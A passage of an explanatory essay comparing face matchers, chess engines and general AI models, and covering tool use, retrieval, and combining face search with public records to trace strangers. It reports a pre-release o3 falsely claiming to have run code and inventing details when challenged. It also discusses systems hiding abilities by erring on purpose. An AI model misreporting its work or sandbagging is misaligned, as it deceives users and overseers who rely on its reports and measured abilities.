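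According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the test used only twenty pairs of photographs, which the researchers chose because people find them difficult. Participants rated how likely each pair was to show the same person. The score, known as AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

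The three expert groups were more accurate than the fingerprint examiners and the students, although individuals varied widely within every group. The four algorithms dated from 2015 to 2017 and improved steadily over that time. All scored within the human range, and the newest beat the median forensic examiner, which made it superhuman compared with a typical expert. The test could not show that it was better than the best people, because four of the five groups included someone with a perfect score.

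Phillips and colleagues also found that averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings. This suggests that the algorithm and the examiners made different mistakes, since averaging helps most when one rater is right where the other is wrong.

People find it harder to pick a face from a list than to judge a single pair. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers averaged 97% on a test of difficult pairs, compared with 90% for forensic examiners and 82% for students. On a test that imitates the work of passport officers, who review the candidates from a computer search, the same groups averaged 76%, 69% and 46%. People who check search results therefore catch some of the machine's mistakes but can't be relied on to catch them all.

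Face-matching systems have improved a great deal since 2017. Grother says they are now far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the person comparing them is tired, rushed or untrained. People may still do better with faces they know well, with twins, or when a small feature such as a mole rules out a match. Grother also estimates that a person can remember roughly 5,000 faces, while a computer with enough processing power can search a gallery of any size.

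### When matchers fail

To show how far the technology had come, Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and used ten algorithms to search for it with other photographs of himself. A photograph from 2021 and a full profile from 2014 both returned the portrait in first place with a high score. But some searches failed. For one photograph, the portrait was not among the first 50 results, and for another, only one algorithm found it, in fifteenth place.

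One man's photographs are only an illustration and don't give an error rate. *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (ID Tech Wire, 2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, with the threshold set so that only one in a thousand searches for someone outside the gallery returned a false match.

Face recognition makes more errors with very poor images, long gaps between photographs, injuries and young faces. In one NIST test, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI searched a gallery of 1.6 million travellers. Among people photographed for the gallery in their early teens, it missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males after ten years. It did best on people photographed for the gallery between the ages of 30 and 60. Some other algorithms did much better on the same test.

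False-match rates also vary by age, sex and place of birth. NIST set the threshold for one Innovatrics algorithm so that its overall false-match rate was three in 100,000. For photos of two different men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about 1 in 24,000 when both were born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550, or 15 times as high, when both were born in Ghana.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes most false matches to real similarity between faces, and says that a group's false match rate can also rise if the training data has too few faces from that group. Better photographs don't remove this problem. False non-matches depend much more on how the photograph is taken, for example with poor lighting for dark skin or with the camera at the wrong height for a very tall person.

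### One search of ten million faces

A false-match rate that is harmless for a single check can produce many mistakes in a search. If a gallery contains $N$ people other than the one in the photograph, and each has the same probability $p$ of a false match, the expected number of false candidates is

$$E = N \times p$$

With ten million faces, $E$ is 10 at a false-match rate of one in a million and 100,000 at a rate of one in a hundred. Even at one in a million, if the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false candidate is $1 - (1-p)^N$, or about 99.995%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the matcher would need a false-match rate of about one in a billion.

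The calculation is harder for real galleries because $p$ differs between groups. At the Innovatrics threshold, ten million comparisons would give about 420 false candidates at the rate for young Polish men and about 6,450 at the rate for young Ghanaian men. NIST also warns that some search algorithms do more than compare faces one by one. The formula does not apply to these algorithms, so measuring their error rates requires a search test.

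### General models on the same pairs

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested general image-and-text models on the tests that researchers use for face-recognition systems. Each model had to answer yes or no to whether two face images showed the same person. Each test set contained 6,000 pairs, half of them showing the same person, so guessing would score 50%.

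The table gives the percentage of pairs that three of the better general models and two specialised matchers got right. The first set uses ordinary photographs from the web, the second has a 30-year age gap, and the third has large differences in pose. The average covers these and three other sets.

| System | Web photographs | 30-year gap | Different poses | Average of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
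| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3% | 66.0% | 75.3% | 81.1% |
| Valley2 | 92.9% | 60.8% | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| InternVL3-38B | 90.1% | 55.7% | 71.2% | 72.6% |
| Matcher trained on synthetic faces | 98.3% | 90.4% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| Matcher trained on real faces | 99.8% | 98.3% | 92.1% | 97.3% |

Qwen2-VL-7B was the best of the 27 general models, and nine of the others averaged within a percentage point of guessing. On the web photographs, Qwen2-VL-7B had an error rate of 6.72%, about 40 times the better matcher's 0.17%. If its errors were split evenly between false matches and false non-matches, a search of ten million faces would return about 672,000 false candidates. At one pair a second, the search would also take a general model nearly 116 days. A matcher is faster because it can store a vector for every face in advance.

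The yes-or-no format probably understates how well the models can tell faces apart. A model that answers yes to every pair scores 50%, even if it gives "yes" a higher probability for the true matches. Testers could instead record that probability and choose a threshold, as they do with a specialised face matcher. This would be a fairer comparison, but it is unlikely to close the whole gap on photographs taken 30 years apart.

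Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel left out commercial models because of the licences on the photographs, so their results don't show how well the strongest general models match faces. Narayan, VS and Patel (2025), in *FaceXBench*, included two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found significant room for improvement. But *FaceXBench* uses multiple-choice questions on 14 face tasks, so its scores aren't comparable with a matcher's accuracy.

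Refusals also complicate the comparison, since a commercial model may follow a policy of not identifying people. Suppose a model refuses to judge 400 of 1,000 pairs and gets 570 of the other 600 right. It scores 95% on the pairs it answered, 57% if each refusal counts as a mistake, and 77% if each counts as half right, the expected score from guessing. The 95% is the best measure of its ability only if the refused pairs are as hard as the rest. The 57% may be more useful to someone deciding whether to use the model.

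Famous faces, by contrast, could inflate a general model's score. At least two of the six sets contain only celebrities, and the model might recognise both photographs as the same film star without being good at comparing strangers. A fair test would use people whose photographs have never been on the web.

### How a chess engine chooses a move

A chess engine searches by listing its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on. An evaluation function estimates how good the position at the end of each sequence is, and the engine works backwards from these estimates, assuming each side will choose its best move.

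Suppose a chess engine is choosing between two moves for White. After the first, Black's two replies lead to positions worth 0 and +1 for White. After the second, Black's replies lead to −5 and +3. Black would choose 0 in the first case and −5 in the second, so White should play the first move. Once the engine has found the −5, it can skip Black's other reply, because the second move is already worse than the first. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets an engine look further ahead in the same time.

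*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes how the leading engines differ. Stockfish, the strongest, combines alpha-beta pruning with a fast evaluation function that now includes a small neural network. AlphaZero and its open-source successor Leela Chess Zero learned by playing against themselves. They use neural networks to guide a different kind of search, which spends most of its time on moves that look promising.

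Chess players compare strength with Elo ratings. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish a rating of 3652 and Leela 3444 on the same computer rating list in April 2026. Under the Elo formula, Stockfish would score about 77 points in 100 games against Leela. The highest official rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Ratings from different websites or lists are only roughly comparable, because each depends on its own pool of opponents, but few chess players doubt that the engines are far stronger than any human.

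A language model normally receives a game as text, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and predicts what comes next. It has no separate board or list of legal moves, so it has to work out where the pieces are from the moves played. A chain of thought can imitate search by writing out possible continuations, but if the model misplaces one piece, the rest of the line is useless. *ChessQA* (2025), a review and test of chess understanding, cites a benchmark in which models have to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. Models fail at this more often as games get longer.

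### Grandmaster chess without search

A neural network can play chess very well without search, so the lack of search alone doesn't explain language models' poor play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, a 2024 Google DeepMind study, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million weights only on chess. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced about 15 billion training examples. The network scored each legal move and played the highest-scoring one, without looking further ahead.

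The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in blitz, a fast form of chess, on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles. Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it could not have solved most of them from memory.

Its rating against other programs was much lower, at 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two pools of players may have inconsistent ratings, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. When the network estimated a winning chance above 99% for each of its top five moves, the researchers checked this with Stockfish and used Stockfish's choice. Without that help, the network sometimes switched between different ways to win and failed to win the game.

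Other networks have since repeated the result. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) is more relevant to language models, because it reports on a Llama-type network trained on chess, with an estimated rating of 2630. A network with a language model's design can therefore play strong chess. But both networks are still narrow systems, because their skill comes from training on chess.

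### General models at the board

General language models play chess far worse than specialised engines. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best model was rated 758 against an engine calibrated to Chess.com, about the level of an average online player. Models that reason at length did best. Some others lost every decisive game because they made too many invalid actions or took too many turns to produce a move.

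*ChessArena* (2025) ranked general models alongside Maia-1100, a small network that imitates club players. Maia came first, ahead of OpenAI's o3. In one mode, the software could not read the format of 51.1% of o3's answers, and only 1.6% were readable but illegal moves, so a poor result in that mode mostly reflects a failure to follow instructions. In another mode, 7.4% of o3's answers were unreadable and 2.1% were illegal moves. If every move had a 2.1% chance of being illegal and o3 got no second attempts, it would get through a 40-move game without an illegal move only about 43% of the time.

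Listing the legal moves in the prompt helps a lot. A Qwen model with 8 billion weights and extra chess training made illegal moves 30.7% of the time without the list and 0.2% with it. The model still had to choose a good move, but it no longer had to work out which moves were legal. A chess engine generates the same list with a few hundred lines of exact code.

Newer models also make fewer notation mistakes when they reason more. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), GPT-5 gave invalid chess notation in 0.67% of its answers at the minimal reasoning setting and 0.07% at the moderate one. Claude Opus did so in 14.4% of its answers. These figures exclude correctly written moves that break the rules, so the full rate of illegal moves could be higher.

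As of April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported no known language model that had reached competition level at chess by reasoning in words. It described o3, which won a 2025 exhibition tournament between AI models, as the best reasoning model at the game. None of these tests includes the strongest models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may play considerably better.

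### What explains the gaps?

Search explains part of the gap in chess. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, search raised Leela's rating from 2418 with one of its networks alone to 2858, and AlphaZero's from 1992 to 2470. A general model rated 758 would remain far below any engine even if it gained the same 440 to 480 points.

Training explains more of the gap. A network trained to predict moves in ordinary game records learns what people tend to play, including their mistakes. DeepMind's network instead learned Stockfish's estimate of the value of every legal move, about 29 per position on average. In a smaller experiment, a network that learned these estimates solved 83.3% of puzzles, while one that learned only Stockfish's preferred move solved 65.7%. Further tests suggested that most of this difference came from having more training examples rather than from the kind of prediction.

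The matchers in the face tests had a similar advantage. Their developers trained them to tell people apart, whereas a general model learns mostly from images paired with text. A caption such as "a smiling woman in a red coat" fits thousands of women, so a model can learn to describe faces well without learning the small differences that distinguish them. FaceLLM, a general model with extra training on faces, averaged 74.0%, compared with 72.1% for the InternVL3 model it came from. The gain was small, so a modest amount of extra training may not be enough.

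Making the models bigger didn't solve the problem either. InternVL3 scored 72.1% with 8 billion weights and 72.6% with 38 billion, and Qwen2.5-VL did worse with 32 billion weights than with 7 billion. So a general system can become larger, and probably better at many other tasks, without getting better at matching faces.

New versions of general models don't always improve on old ones. On faces, Idefics rose from 50.1% to 66.7% and then 74.1% over three generations, but the 7-billion-weight Qwen model fell from 81.1% to 76.6% in one. In chess, Ruoss and colleagues measured a rating of 1755 for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023. That is nearly 1,000 points above the best model in *LLM CHESS*. The ratings come from different pools of opponents, and the older model had the advantage of continuing a game record, which is probably how it had seen most of its chess. Even so, a difference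 this large casts doubt on the premise that a system keeps its old abilities as it gains new ones.

A developer could probably close much of the chess gap by training a general model on the kind of data DeepMind used for its network. Generating that data took Stockfish the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor, or about nine days on a thousand. The general model would also have to keep its other skills while learning from the data, which none of these studies tested. But developers have little commercial reason to try, because Stockfish is free and a general model can call it as a tool.

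## What does a general system gain from calculators, databases and search?

The composition argument relies on hand-overs, such as a general system calling Stockfish for a chess move. It works only if too little speed or accuracy is lost in the hand-over to cancel the tool's advantage, and researchers can now measure those losses.

Take a model that has to work out what 317 boxes cost at £48.65 each. It must notice that it needs an exact product, choose the calculator from the tools on offer, and write 317 × 48.65 in the required format. The calculator returns 15,422.05, and the model then has to read that number and use it properly in its answer. If each step can succeed only after the one before it, the chance that the whole chain works is

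$$P = p_{\text{choose}} \times p_{\text{input}} \times p_{\text{run}} \times p_{\text{use}}$$

In an invented example, a model notices that it needs a calculator and chooses it 98% of the time, enters the right input 97% of the time, and uses the result correctly 99% of the time. If the calculator is always right, $P$ is about 0.94. A skipped call does less harm than a wrong one, because the model may still get the answer right unaided. If it does so for half of the skipped calls, the system's accuracy is about 95%.

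Multiplying the rates is exactly right if testers measured each step only on cases where the earlier steps had worked. If they measured the steps separately, multiplying assumes that failures are independent, but a long, confusing question can make every step harder at once. This hardly matters for a single call, since 94% of the chains would work if no two failures fell on the same question, and 97% would if the failures overlapped as much as possible. Mohsenvand (2026) proves more generally in *Sketchpad* that the chance of a wrong answer from a series of calculations is at most the sum of the chances of the separate failures, however they are related.

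Whether calls fail independently matters much more for a long job. If a job needs twenty calls in a row, each with a 94% chance of success, and failures are independent, all twenty succeed only about 30% of the time. If all the failures occurred in the same 6% of jobs, 94% of jobs would succeed.

### Checking and trying again

A system can also check its answer and try again if the check fails. If the check catches a share $d$ of wrong answers and never rejects a right one, the success rate after one retry is

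$$P' = P + (1 - P) \times d \times P$$

With $P$ at 0.94 and $d$ at 0.8, this gives about 98.5%. Unlimited retries would raise it only to 98.7%, because the check misses a fifth of the wrong answers each time. The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but a model that misread the question once may well misread it again.

Good checks are easy to find in algebra. Mohsenvand's program tests a solution by substituting it into the equation, and it rejected all 200 wrong solutions he planted. It tests an expansion by setting $x$ to 1. For example, $(x+2)^2$ is 9 when $x$ is 1, and so is the correct expansion, $x^2 + 4x + 4$. The wrong expansion $x^2 + 5x + 4$ gives 10, so the program rejects it. But $x^2 + 5x + 3$ gives 9 and passes, because its two errors cancel out. These checks don't help if the model has turned a word problem into the wrong equation, because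 a correct solution to that equation still passes.

### The same models with and without tools

Tools help most when the need for them is obvious. *OccamLLM* (Dugan, Jiménez-Benetó and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on nine operations, including multiplying seven-digit numbers and taking square roots. Without tools, GPT-4o averaged 39.5% and got none of the multiplications right. With a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, it missed only 3 of 1,800 problems. However, on a set of tests made up mostly of word problems, the code interpreter did not improve the average score, because most of the arithmetic was easy and the reasoning was the hard part.

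Mohsenvand (2026) found the same contrast in a small model, a version of Qwen with 0.8 billion weights that he trained to send calculations to an exact calculator. On wordings absent from its training, the model made 98.9% of the calls it should have made, and 99.4% of its calls were appropriate. It wrote the right calculation for 98.3% of expressions that appeared in ordinary prose, but for 92.8% of word problems. Hofstadter expected the intelligent part of such a machine to make the mistakes, as the language model did here.

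The training also damaged the model's reasoning. On 1,069 new school word problems, the original model solved 54.9% without the calculator, and the trained one solved 49.1% with it. The trained model did worse both on problems where it called the calculator and on those where it didn't, so the calls alone can't explain the loss. Teaching the original model through examples in the prompt instead lowered its accuracy on word problems by at least 34 percentage points.

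The best models now need a calculator less for accuracy than for speed. Mohsenvand also gave models 220 problems to solve without tools: sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207, and all their mistakes were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. But *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that reasoning models without tools used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. GPT-4o with its code interpreter averaged just over 54 tokens.

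Search is harder to use well than a calculator because its results can be irrelevant or wrong. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to describe 500 people, places and other entities from real chat logs. Each model did the task without web search, with a required search for every question, and with the freedom to choose whether to search. The table gives scores out of 1 for five of the models. The last column takes the better of the first two results for each question, which is the score a model would get if it always chose correctly whether to search.

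| Model | No search | Always search | Free choice | Searches when free | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |

Search helped the weaker models a lot and GPT-5.5 hardly at all. Without search, GPT-OSS-120B described 150 of the entities well. Requiring it to search made 48 of those descriptions worse and improved 154 of the other 350.

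The hindsight figures exaggerate how much better the models could have chosen, at least for GPT-5.5, whose answers varied at random between attempts. Picking the better of two attempts raises a score even if the tool does nothing. If a model is right 85% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of two attempts is right 97.75% of the time. The Mistral model's result is easier to interpret. Search would have raised its score by 0.13, but the model never searched when it had the choice.

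### How tool calls go wrong

Small models often fail to call a tool they need. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four open models 4,000 arithmetic problems. They counted a model as needing a calculator for a problem if it got the answer wrong in at least one of ten unaided attempts. When offered a calculator, Qwen3-8B failed to use it on 24% of the problems where it needed one, and the other three models failed to use it on 70% to 75% of theirs. Qwen3-8B's more common error was calling the calculator unnecessarily, which it did on 45% of the problems it could reliably solve alone.

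The test is strict, since a model that is right nine times out of ten will usually not need the calculator. Still, Cheng and colleagues found that they could often predict from a model's internal signals whether it needed help, and that most of the mismatches arose in the step from this signal to the tool call. They describe this as a gap between knowing and doing. "Knowing" may be too strong, because a network does not necessarily use every pattern that researchers can detect in it.

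Instructions are a crude way to correct a model's decisions about when to use tools. According to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), prompts that discourage tool use also reduce the calls that models need for hard tasks, while telling a model to use tools "only if necessary" changes almost nothing. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found a similar trade-off between unnecessary and missing calls. It instead proposes monitoring a small number of neurons and intervening only when they show signs of a bad decision.

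Models also call tools that cannot help. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when every available tool was irrelevant to the question, leading models made a call 19.8% of the time on average, and the error rate of open-source models rose to 37.5%. A call can also fail because the model invents a tool name or supplies bad input. In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a test of long jobs involving many tools, most models succeeded less often when they made more of these errors, and the correlation was strongest for GPT-5. Harder jobs may cause both the errors and the failures, though, so the correlation doesn't show how much each bad call reduces the chance of success.

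Even a correct tool call doesn't help if its result has no effect on the answer. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined models that call tools to get another view of an image. Qwen3-VL-8B mostly made calls when it was already confident of its answer, so the new image could add almost nothing. Another model, DeepEyes, made calls whose images contributed no useful evidence. The number of tool calls was therefore a poor measure of how carefully either model examined the picture.

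A model can also claim to have used a tool when it has not. In April 2025, the research laboratory Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool for running code. In one conversation, it claimed to have done the calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When challenged, it often invented more details to defend its claim. Users can catch such a claim only if they can see the record of real tool calls kept by the surrounding software.

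### Building the calculator in

A built-in module removes some of these steps, because the model does not have to write out a request and wait for a reply. OccamLLM, built by Dugan and colleagues, adds exact arithmetic to Meta's Llama 3 without changing the model's weights. Before each new token, a small added network uses Llama's internal signals to select an operation, such as addition. An ordinary program extracts the latest numbers from the text, and an exact calculator applies the operation to them. A separate switch, which also uses the internal signals, determines whether the next piece of text will be this result or Llama's own prediction.

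OccamLLM made no mistakes in 9,000 single calculations of the same kinds that GPT-4o attempted with its code interpreter, and it produced each result in one pass through the network. Its weakness was the switch, which sometimes turned the calculator on at the wrong moment. On two sets of word problems, the smaller version did noticeably worse than plain Llama. OccamLLM also could not handle an expression such as 3 + 5 + 7, which needs two operations. A later version could combine up to three operations, with 96.1% accuracy on the longest expressions, compared with 40.2% for plain Llama.

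*IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) puts a calculator inside a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The module sits after the network's first layer and runs once, when the user's question is complete. One part converts the model's internal signals for the question into digits and an operation. The calculator then computes the answer on the same chip that runs the model. Another part writes the answer into the internal signals of the tokens that follow, through adjustable gates that can close when a question involves no arithmetic.

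Developers normally train a network by tracing an error in its answer back through the layers and adjusting each weight slightly. This doesn't work through a calculator, which accepts only definite digits, so Dietz and Klakow trained the module's reading part separately by showing it which numbers and operation it should have sent.

A Llama model with an added calculator module got 99% of additions, subtractions and multiplications right, and 98% of divisions, on a test with numbers of up to five digits. The same Llama model with a similar amount of extra training but no calculator got 22% of multiplications right. The module handles numbers only up to a length fixed in advance, and it was not tested on word problems.

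These experiments weaken the objection that a mind cannot use the hardware it runs on. Engineers gave a language model access to exact arithmetic through its internal signals, and Dietz and Klakow added only 17 million weights to do it. The clearest benefit of a built-in module is speed, but closer integration did not guarantee greater accuracy. GPT-4o got 0.2% of its problems wrong with an ordinary code tool, while Dietz and Klakow's module got 1% to 2% of easier ones wrong. The module's calculator was exact, so the mistakes must have come from passing numbers into and out of it.

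In Mohsenvand's calculator, by contrast, the network does the arithmetic and ordinary software tracks the position in the calculation. The software gives the model the current operation and an image of three cells, such as two digits and a carry. The model produces a digit, the next carry and the next operation, and the software writes these down and moves on. Only 2,446 combinations of operation and image can occur, and Mohsenvand checked the model on all of them. This guarantees correct steps for numbers of any length if the software is correct. He also proves that no finite set of tests could give this guarantee if the model could read its earlier steps, as models do in a chain of thought.

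The guarantee makes arithmetic much slower. Adding or subtracting numbers with up to 20 digits took a median of 2 seconds on a laptop, and dividing to ten decimal places took 7 seconds. A pocket calculator is much faster at both.

### How retrieval works

One of the two main ways a model can get data from outside its weights is by querying a database. It writes a query, such as a request for every invoice over £10,000 from March, and the database returns exactly the records that match. If the model misspells a customer's name, the database may correctly return nothing, and the model may wrongly conclude that the customer doesn't exist.

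Ordinary documents need a looser kind of search. The software cuts them into passages and uses a neural network to turn each passage into a vector, much as a face matcher does with a photograph. It also turns the question into a vector, finds the passages with the closest vectors, and puts their text in the model's context window. The model can then answer from that text instead of relying on its weights. Dietz and Klakow suggest that a built-in module could look up records the way theirs does sums, but they did not build one.

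For retrieval to work, the collection has to contain the right document, the search has to find it, the relevant passage has to reach the model, and the model has to interpret it correctly. Giving the model more passages makes it more likely that the right one is included, but also adds irrelevant text that can mislead the model.

PaperQA2, a research system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, lets a language model direct the search. The model writes keywords to find papers, and the software ranks passages from them by their vectors. A language model then summarises the best passages and scores their relevance to the question. If the evidence looks poor, the system can change its keywords or follow citations to other papers. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) reports that a version with a fixed sequence of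 steps was significantly less accurate.

A study compared PaperQA2 with nine people who had or were studying for a doctorate in biology or a related science. The test had 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings that appeared in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. The participants had about a week, could use any online tools and their universities' journal subscriptions, and earned between $3 and $12 per question, depending on performance. Both the participants and PaperQA2 could decline to answer.

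When PaperQA2 gave an answer, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the people. Across all the questions, PaperQA2 got 66.0% right and the people got 67.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures imply that PaperQA2 answered about 11% of all the questions wrongly, compared with 24% for the people. PaperQA2 did better mainly because it declined more often when it lacked evidence. If a right answer earns one point and a declined question earns none, PaperQA2 scores higher when a wrong answer loses more than about a seventh of a point.

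"Superhuman" is therefore accurate for only one of the two measures, and the test involved finding facts rather than judging them. Skarlinski and colleagues also used many of the questions to improve the system during development, although it did about as well on 101 new ones.

### Searching the open web

OpenAI's BrowseComp test, released in 2025, uses the whole web instead of scientific papers. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes its 1,266 questions, which cover subjects such as history, science and entertainment and are written to have short answers that are hard to find but easy to verify. A typical question describes someone through several obscure facts that are not all on one page.

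OpenAI asked people to attempt nearly all of the questions without AI help. They gave up on about 71%, usually after two hours, and about 86% of the answers they gave were correct, so they solved about a quarter overall. In OpenAI's original results, GPT-4o scored 0.6% without web access and 1.9% with it. Deep Research, an OpenAI system trained specifically for long searches, scored 51.5%. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

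The GPT-4o result is a problem for the composition argument. Adding a search engine gave the model almost no ability to answer these questions, and the large gains came from training models to search persistently and combine what they found. Unlike a calculator, a search engine depends mostly on the skill of its user.

### Comparing people and machines with the same tools

A person with a calculator, a search engine and access to the same journals has most of the tools in these experiments, so Burnell and colleagues' rule that both sides should get equal tools seems fair. The one exception should be the system under test and others like it. If the person could use that system, they could copy its answers, and no system could ever be superhuman. The participants in the BrowseComp test worked under this restriction.

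Giving people the same tools removes the machine's advantage in exact calculation and stored data, but not in reading speed. PaperQA2 used an average of 14.5 papers per question. At 6,000 words a paper and 250 words a minute, a person would need nearly six hours to read them in full. A skilled researcher would usually skim instead and guess where the answer is. The machine's speed matters more when a job requires reading everything, such as checking every contract a company has signed for one unusual clause.

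Another advantage of software is that many copies can work at once. A version of PaperQA2 wrote 240 encyclopaedia articles about human genes, averaging about eight minutes and $4.48 each. One copy would need about 33 hours to write them all, while 240 copies could finish in little more time than the longest article takes. The total cost was about $1,075, far less than the cost of hiring 240 specialists. Experts who did not know where each statement came from found that 13.5% of the system's statements cited a source that did not support them, compared with 24.9% in the matching Wikipedia articles. Volunteers write Wikipedia, so this does not show that the system writes better than a specialist who has time to do it well.

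Copies are less useful for catching mistakes. If three people each independently get 10% of questions wrong, a majority vote is wrong less than 3% of the time. Three copies of one model have the same weights, so they tend to misunderstand the same questions. In the worst case, they all make the same mistakes, and the vote is still wrong 10% of the time.

### Joining a face matcher to search and records

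Tools used together can do things that none of them can do alone. A face matcher can find another photograph of a stranger, but it can't find where that person lives. A search engine can find the web page that contains the matching photograph. A public records database can supply an address, but only to someone who already knows the person's name. A general system can get from the original photograph to a home address by reading the web page, working out which name belongs to the face, and looking up that name in the records.

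In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated a system of this kind called I-XRAY. It used camera glasses, a public face search engine, a language model and websites that sell personal records, all of which were already available. The language model extracted names and other details from messy web pages, a job that had previously needed a person.

Combining the tools can also make the identification more accurate. At a false-match rate of one in a million, a search of ten million faces returns about ten wrong candidates. Suppose the photograph shows an employer's badge, and only one person in a thousand works there. If a false match is no more likely than anyone else to work there, checking employment records reduces the expected number of wrong candidates from 10 to 0.01. Often a false match will be more likely to work there, because people who look alike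 tend to be similar in age, sex and ancestry, and a workplace may employ many people from the same group. If each false match were 20 times as likely, the expected number would be 0.2.

Errors also pass from one tool to the next. If the system accepts a false face match, the search engine and database may work perfectly and still return the wrong person's real name, employer and address. These accurate details can make the mistake more convincing than the face match alone.

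A patient investigator with the same tools could trace one stranger in perhaps half an hour. Tracing 500 people at a demonstration would take 250 hours, which few investigators would attempt without a strong reason. A system that ran 500 copies of itself could trace them all while the demonstration was still going on.

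## Can an ability be deliberately weakened or removed?

A developer can hide, block or remove an ability that many people would rather a system did not have, such as tracing every stranger in a crowd. A system with a hidden ability can still do the task but gives worse results on purpose. A block, such as a refusal or a missing tool, stops the system from using an ability it still has. Removal leaves nothing in the system that can do the task.

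Hidden, blocked and removed abilities differ in what it takes to get them back. A hidden ability returns as soon as the system stops underperforming, and a blocked one returns when somebody lifts the block. A removed ability returns only if somebody builds or trains it again. A user who sees a wrong answer usually can't tell which of these caused it.

### Mistakes made on purpose

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes how a machine might hide an ability in the imitation game, now known as the Turing test. A judge puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. One objection was that the judge could identify the machine by its accuracy at arithmetic. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes to confuse the judge.

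The same paper contains a sample conversation in which the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the reply is 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721, and a person would get 105,621 by forgetting to carry a 1 from the tens to the hundreds. Turing does not comment on the error, so it may have been his own slip.

Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a fault makes a machine do something its designers did not intend, from errors of conclusion, in which its output is false. A machine that deliberately gives the wrong sum 105,621 makes an error of conclusion while functioning correctly.

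Making convincing mistakes also takes skill. A program that added a random number to each answer might make errors that no careful adult would make. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) argue that fully specifying the limits of human thought is at least as hard as passing the Turing test. A program that knew which questions people can answer in a given time, and what they would reply, could use this knowledge to pass the test.

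### Weak opponents in games

Game developers deliberately weaken computer opponents because players want to win. Lars Lidén's 2003 chapter on intentional mistakes gave eleven ways to do this, and Laird and Jamin's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Computer Games*, list them with examples. Computer-controlled enemies should miss with their first shot, give a warning before they attack, and take turns when they outnumber the player. They should sometimes fumble while reloading or walk into a trap they know how to avoid. They should ease off when the player is nearly dead.

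Enemies should also have terrible aim. In the shooting game *Half-Life*, their shots could spread across as much as 40 degrees. If they spread evenly from side to side, about one in fourteen would be in line with a player half a metre wide and ten metres away. The program can still calculate the exact direction to the player, so a small change to the code would restore their aim.

Lidén's rule against cheating is that an enemy should not know where the player is without seeing or hearing them. This restricts the program's information but doesn't reduce its skill.

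Players can also exploit a predictable handicap. Some racing games slow the cars in front and speed up those behind to keep the race close. Laird and Jamin warn that a player who notices this can drive slowly until the end of the race and then overtake.

Chess programs are also too good, so programmers make them sometimes choose a weaker move or blunder intentionally, according to The Strong National Museum of Play's *To err is human, to forgive divine*. Stockfish's FAQ describes the engine as so far ahead of people that its strength is almost impossible to measure on a human scale. If we take its computer-list rating of 3652 at face value, a player rated 1500 would score about one point in 240,000 games under the Elo formula.

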